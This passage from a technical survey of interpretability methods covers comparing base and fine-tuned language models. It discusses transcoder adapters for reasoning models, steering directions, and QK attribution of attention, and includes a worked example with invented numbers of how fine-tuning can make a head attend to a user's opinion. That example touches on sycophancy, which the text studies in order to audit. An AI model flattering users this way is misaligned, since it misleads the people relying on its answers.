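Removing both sets also shortened the average answer from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four tests and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME 2025. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary on easier problems, though it may help on harder ones.

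The effect carries over to the tuned model. Its MLP changes are part of the ordinary weights, so it has no adapter features to switch off. Hu and colleagues instead added copies of the selected features with reversed write directions. At full strength, the copies made the text incoherent, but at half strength they shortened the answers with a slight loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the features describe the tuned model itself and not just its replacement.

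The same adapter also shows the limits of counting features. A language model sorted 7,000 of the adapter's features by the text on which they are active, classing 48 per cent as general language, 37 per cent as mathematics, science or code, and 8.6 per cent as specific to reasoning models. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that distillation taught the model more about these subjects than about how to reason. But a count gives every feature the same weight, and 2.4 per cent of the features account for more than half the length of the model's answers.

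### New features or changed connections?

Every adapter feature represents new computation, because the base MLP still does the old computation, but the directions the feature reads from and writes to are not necessarily new. If both directions already had a meaning in the base model, the feature acts as a new connection between old features. If it writes to a direction that the base model never used, it is a new feature in the ordinary sense.

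The hesitation output features look more like new connections. They write towards words that the base model could already produce, and the graph suggests that they read mostly old representations. However, Hu and colleagues did not match the features' read directions to base-model features. In a separate test, they ran the same text through the base and tuned models and checked whether each model's activations would activate the adapter features on the same inputs as in the replacement model. Agreement was substantially higher for the tuned model, so the base model's activations don't contain everything that the adapter features read, at least not in the same form. This result covers adapter features in general, so the hesitation features could be an exception.

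More direct evidence of reuse comes from a different pair of models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave both models reasoning transcripts written by the distilled one and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the text changes course. Subtracting the average activation over the transcripts gave one direction for each model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

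Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model's direction did not directly promote these words, so later layers of the distilled model must respond to it in a way the base model's do not.

Rewiring would explain why a direction exists in both models but affects only one model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't locate the changed connection, which could run through attention or an MLP. Ward and colleagues also found that the direction was active in many places where the model did not change course and inactive in some where it did, so it is only part of the mechanism.

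Other kinds of training may change a model differently. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce reasoning by steering base models. They trained directions that make a base model perform certain kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. Whenever the base and reasoning models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add.

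On mathematics tests, this recovered about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that their method may instead have found poor directions for the distilled models. The method recovered almost none of the gap for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which makes sense if the base model has the relevant direction but nothing downstream responds to it.

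The adapter results come from a single pair of models, and the tuned one is distilled. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, an adapter for a model trained with reinforcement learning might contain fewer new abilities and more features that activate old directions at the right moment. There might also be less MLP change for the adapter to capture if the main change is in attention, as the swaps between training stages suggest for sycophancy. An adapter takes the tuned attention weights as given. It can show that a template feature influences a hesitation feature thousands of tokens later, but not whether fine-tuning changed the heads that connect them or what makes those heads attend to the formatting tokens.

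## How can a change in attention be traced to features?

Standard attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so an edge between two positions shows what information the heads carried but not why they attended to that position. The edge also sums the contributions of all heads, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

For some prompts, this leaves out the main part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally". The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show how it found the right word to copy. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs to answer such questions. It splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features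 (QK attribution) and records how much each head contributes to an edge (head loadings).

### QK attribution

A head's score before softmax is the dot product of a query and a key, which are linear functions of the residual stream at the reading position and at the position it reads from. If a dictionary describes both stream vectors as sums of features, multiplying out the dot product gives one term for each pair of features:

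query side: x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

key side: y = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼmᵢⱼ, where mᵢⱼ = (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √n

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are feature activations, the d's are write directions, and n is the length of the query and key vectors. The interaction mᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature i at the reading position draws the head's attention towards feature j. If a is 3, b is 2 and m is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The full sum also has terms for the dictionary's offset and reconstruction error on both the query and key sides.

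The interaction depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computes it for every pair of features without running the model on any text, then applies softmax to estimate how each query feature would divide its attention among the key features. Comparing two models' interactions could reveal a change that the comparison text doesn't trigger. However, many large interactions probably connect features that never occur together, as with the virtual weights between MLP features. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by position, so the interaction varies with the distance between the two tokens.

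### Head loadings

Two features several layers apart can be connected through a long chain of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, there are 33 routes through one layer and 33⁵, or about 39 million, through five. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has an MLP part, a part that passes straight through the stream, and an attention part that is a simple sum over heads. For head h, the term in this sum is

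head loading = aₛ aₜ (dₜ · WₒWᵥdₛ) Aₕ

where s is the source feature, t is the target feature, and Aₕ is the head's attention weight between their positions. If two heads have loadings of 0.9 and 0.3, the first supplies three quarters of the attention part. A researcher can then apply QK attribution to the heads that matter for an edge instead of examining every head in the model.

With residual-stream dictionaries, influence through an MLP is no longer linear, so the parts of the graph that run through MLPs may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because when they instead combined transcoders with dictionaries for the attention outputs, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

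### Induction and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carries the name to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores come partly from a general search for names and partly from a search for names of aunts and uncles. The word "Sally" has the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" because other heads have already moved information to it from the preceding "Aunt". In those heads, first-name features on the query side match features for titles before names on the key side.

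To test the account, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' key computations. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. The intervention left the name's features available for copying, so the result is good evidence that the key-side features determine where the heads attend.

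Several feature matches can contribute to one attention score. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" features match key-side features for the token after "Mary". Features for names of aunts and uncles also match between the query and key sides. Pairs that mix the two kinds of feature contribute little, so these seem to be two separate reasons for attention to "Sue".

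The question about the end of the Second World War suggested but did not establish that features active on the correct option steer attention towards it. QK attribution supports this idea. Key-side "correct answer" features interact with the query side's constant offset, so the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers. Query features for a multiple-choice setting strengthen that tendency. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side of option B, and in some runs they also added them to option A or C. They report that the model's responses confirmed the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model identifies the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

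In another example, the answer can depend on which heads carry an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that represent a plausible or a mismatched statement receive input from fairly generic noun features and banana features on the word "banana". These inputs vary somewhat, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The clearest difference is that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Fine-tuning that altered these interactions could also change the model's answer while leaving the banana features unchanged.

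### Competition, compensation and error

These examples come from a few prompts in one model. A position's score also doesn't determine by itself how much a head attends to that position, because softmax normalizes the scores across all positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because another word's score is low. QK attribution gives the positive and negative terms for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

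Other heads can also compensate. When Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to "Sally", heads in later layers seem to have taken over, which they call the "hydra head" effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same result by altering fewer than half as many heads. In a model diff, a large change in a head's attention may therefore have little effect on the output.

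Reconstruction error is a greater problem for attention scores than for single activations because it affects both the query and the key. Suppose features account for 90 per cent of the query and 90 per cent of the key along the relevant direction. Pairs of features then explain 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the score. If both figures fall to 70 per cent because the dictionary fits a tuned model poorly, pairs of features explain only 49 per cent of the score.

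### Splitting a change between weights and inputs

QK attribution describes one model, but it can be extended to two. The heads of a tuned model correspond to those of its base model, so an auditor can compare the same head's score on the same text. With a prime for the tuned model, the change in score splits exactly:

s′ − s = Σ ab(m′ − m) + Σ (a′b′ − ab)m′

The sums run over all pairs of features, with the offset and error treated as additional components. The first sum is the effect of changed weights on the old activations, and the second is the effect of changed inputs on a head with the new weights. The split is like the one for an edge in an attribution graph, except that an attention score has an input on each side.

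In this example with invented numbers, a head at the answer's position can attend to either the user's opinion or a relevant fact. A query feature for "a verdict is due" has an activation of 2. The opinion feature has an activation of 2 and an interaction of 0.25, while the fact feature has an activation of 1 and an interaction of 0.5. Both positions score 1 (2 × 2 × 0.25 and 2 × 1 × 0.5), so the head gives each an attention weight of 0.50.

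Suppose fine-tuning changes the query weights so that the opinion's interaction rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The opinion now scores 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3, the gap becomes 2, and softmax gives the opinion a weight of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. The changed-weights sum is 2 × 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2. Every source feature has the same activation as before, so the changed-inputs sum is 0, and a feature-level diff at any point before this head would show no change. If the value and output weights pass the opinion on at full strength, its contribution to a later "agree with the user" feature rises from 2 × 0.50 = 1 to 2 × 0.88 = 1.76.

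The table compares this case with two changes in the inputs.

| Case | Query feature | Opinion feature | Opinion's interaction | Opinion's score | Fact's score | Attention to the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Changed weights | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Stronger opinion feature | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Stronger query feature | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

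The opinion's score rises from 1 to 3 in all three changed cases, but attention doesn't change when only the query feature becomes stronger, because the fact's score rises by the same amount. An auditor should therefore split the gap between two positions' scores, rather than a single score. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so splitting it accounts exactly for the change in that ratio. Equal increases in the gap can change the attention weight itself by different amounts. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the opinion's weight, but widening it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04.

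If a pair of features is inactive in the base model, ab is 0, so the pair's whole contribution is counted under changed inputs, even if the weights have changed too. An equally exact version of the identity uses the tuned activations in the first sum and the base interaction in the second. This fixes the problem for those pairs but creates it for pairs that are inactive in the tuned model. Reporting both versions would show how much the result depends on the choice.

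Comparing the two models feature by feature requires one dictionary for both, as with attribution graphs. A crosscoder provides one, but its shared activations would make changed inputs look like changed weights. Encoding each model's activations separately with a fixed base dictionary avoids this problem but leaves a larger error in the tuned model.

The totals, however, don't require a dictionary. Let M stand for W_QᵀW_K / √n. Then

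s′ − s = x · (M′ − M)y + (x′ · M′y′ − x · M′y)

An auditor could calculate this from the two models' weights and normalised activations, then use features only to explain the larger part. For sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues' weight copies already suggest that changed inputs account for most of the change between a base and a chat model. Their attention swaps between later checkpoints transfer both parts at once, so the calculation would add information there.

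*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces changes in attention within a single model, where the weights stay fixed and only the inputs change. Zou and colleagues add a concept vector to the activations at one of ten token positions and ask the model to name the position. Three models answer correctly in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The resulting change in attention scores splits exactly into a query part and a key part. When Zou and colleagues redirected one or two heads per model to a different candidate position, that position became the most common answer. The split can therefore describe attention shifts that affect behaviour, but it has not yet been used to separate the effects of new weights from those of new inputs.

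### Other ways to take attention apart

QK attribution examines one head at a time, which may be the wrong unit. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders to replace an attention layer. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to another, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This is evidence for attention superposition, in which one attentional behaviour is spread over several heads and each head can take part in several behaviours. If so, fine-tuning could change a behaviour through small score changes in many heads. A multitoken transcoder could show which information moves through which heads, but it can't explain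 the attention patterns because it takes them from the original model.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns its own attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to replace the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active on any token. Each small head writes in a single direction, and groups of 128 share query and key weights. For the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to final digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

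Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa heads with transcoders and list the pairs of query and key features behind each head's attention. Lorsa would have the same problems of fit and matching in a model diff as transcoders do.

Attention-causal communication (ACC) works without a replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces an improved version, ACC++. It uses singular value decomposition to write a head's combined query-key matrix as a sum of terms, each pairing a query direction with a key direction. The part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one, recomputing the softmax each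 time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Recomputing the softmax accounts for competition between positions, which a list of score contributions doesn't do automatically.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on prompts that require a model to work out which of two people receives something. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. Fine-tuning could produce a similar difference, which a list of important heads would not show. But the signals are harder to describe than dictionary features. An automatic procedure found descriptions that fitted better than chance for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Fine-tuning would also change the paired directions, so an auditor would have to match them between models.

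An auditor who already suspects a particular feature could use contrastive covariances. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries q, keys k⁺ that match the query in one chosen respect, and keys k⁻ that don't. They then compute

ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

If everything else stays the same, ΔC isolates the part of the query and key spaces that handles this match. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied prompts that describe which object is in which box. The relevant heads match objects by both their order in the text and their identity. Swapping the order and identity parts between two keys moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Some of the score remained unexplained.

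The contrast comes from the prompts, so an auditor could apply it to a base and a tuned model without a shared dictionary. The auditor has to know what to look for, so the contrast is better for testing a suspected change than for discovering one.

These studies differ on how many dimensions a match needs. Most ACC++ signals use a single pair of directions, and in Lee and colleagues' work a category such as "fruit" needs only one dimension. Matching objects by identity takes nine or ten. Lorsa became less accurate when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions, and Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reproduce attention patterns from a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches. When a match has many dimensions, QK attribution would spread it over many pairs of features, so one change from fine-tuning could look like dozens of small ones.

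*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the weights instead. It splits a head's query and key matrices into simple parts and measures how strongly each pair of parts interacts, both in general and on a given input. This approach could suit a model diff because fine-tuning changes the weights, but the parts of one model would still need to be matched to those of the other.

### Comparisons of base and tuned models

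No published study seems to apply QK attribution or any of these alternatives to a base model and its tuned version. In February 2026, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* described extending sparse attention methods to differences between models as an open question.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the closest comparison of attribution graphs, between GPT-2 and a version trained further to use as few attention connections as possible. Each model has its own cross-layer transcoder. The sparse version needs on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90 per cent of an edge. The comparison shows that training can greatly simplify the routes between features, but it doesn't identify which feature interactions changed. The training also targeted attention directly, so the result is weak evidence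 about ordinary fine-tuning.

Perlman and colleagues compare what each head attends to before and after ordinary LoRA tuning, but they use three hand-defined properties and don't separate the effects of changed weights from those of changed inputs. Besides the shifts towards the query and rare words in the middle layers, they found that attention to exact word matches generally fell from layer 11 on, then rose in the last layer. Attention to rare words fell in layers 20 to 32.
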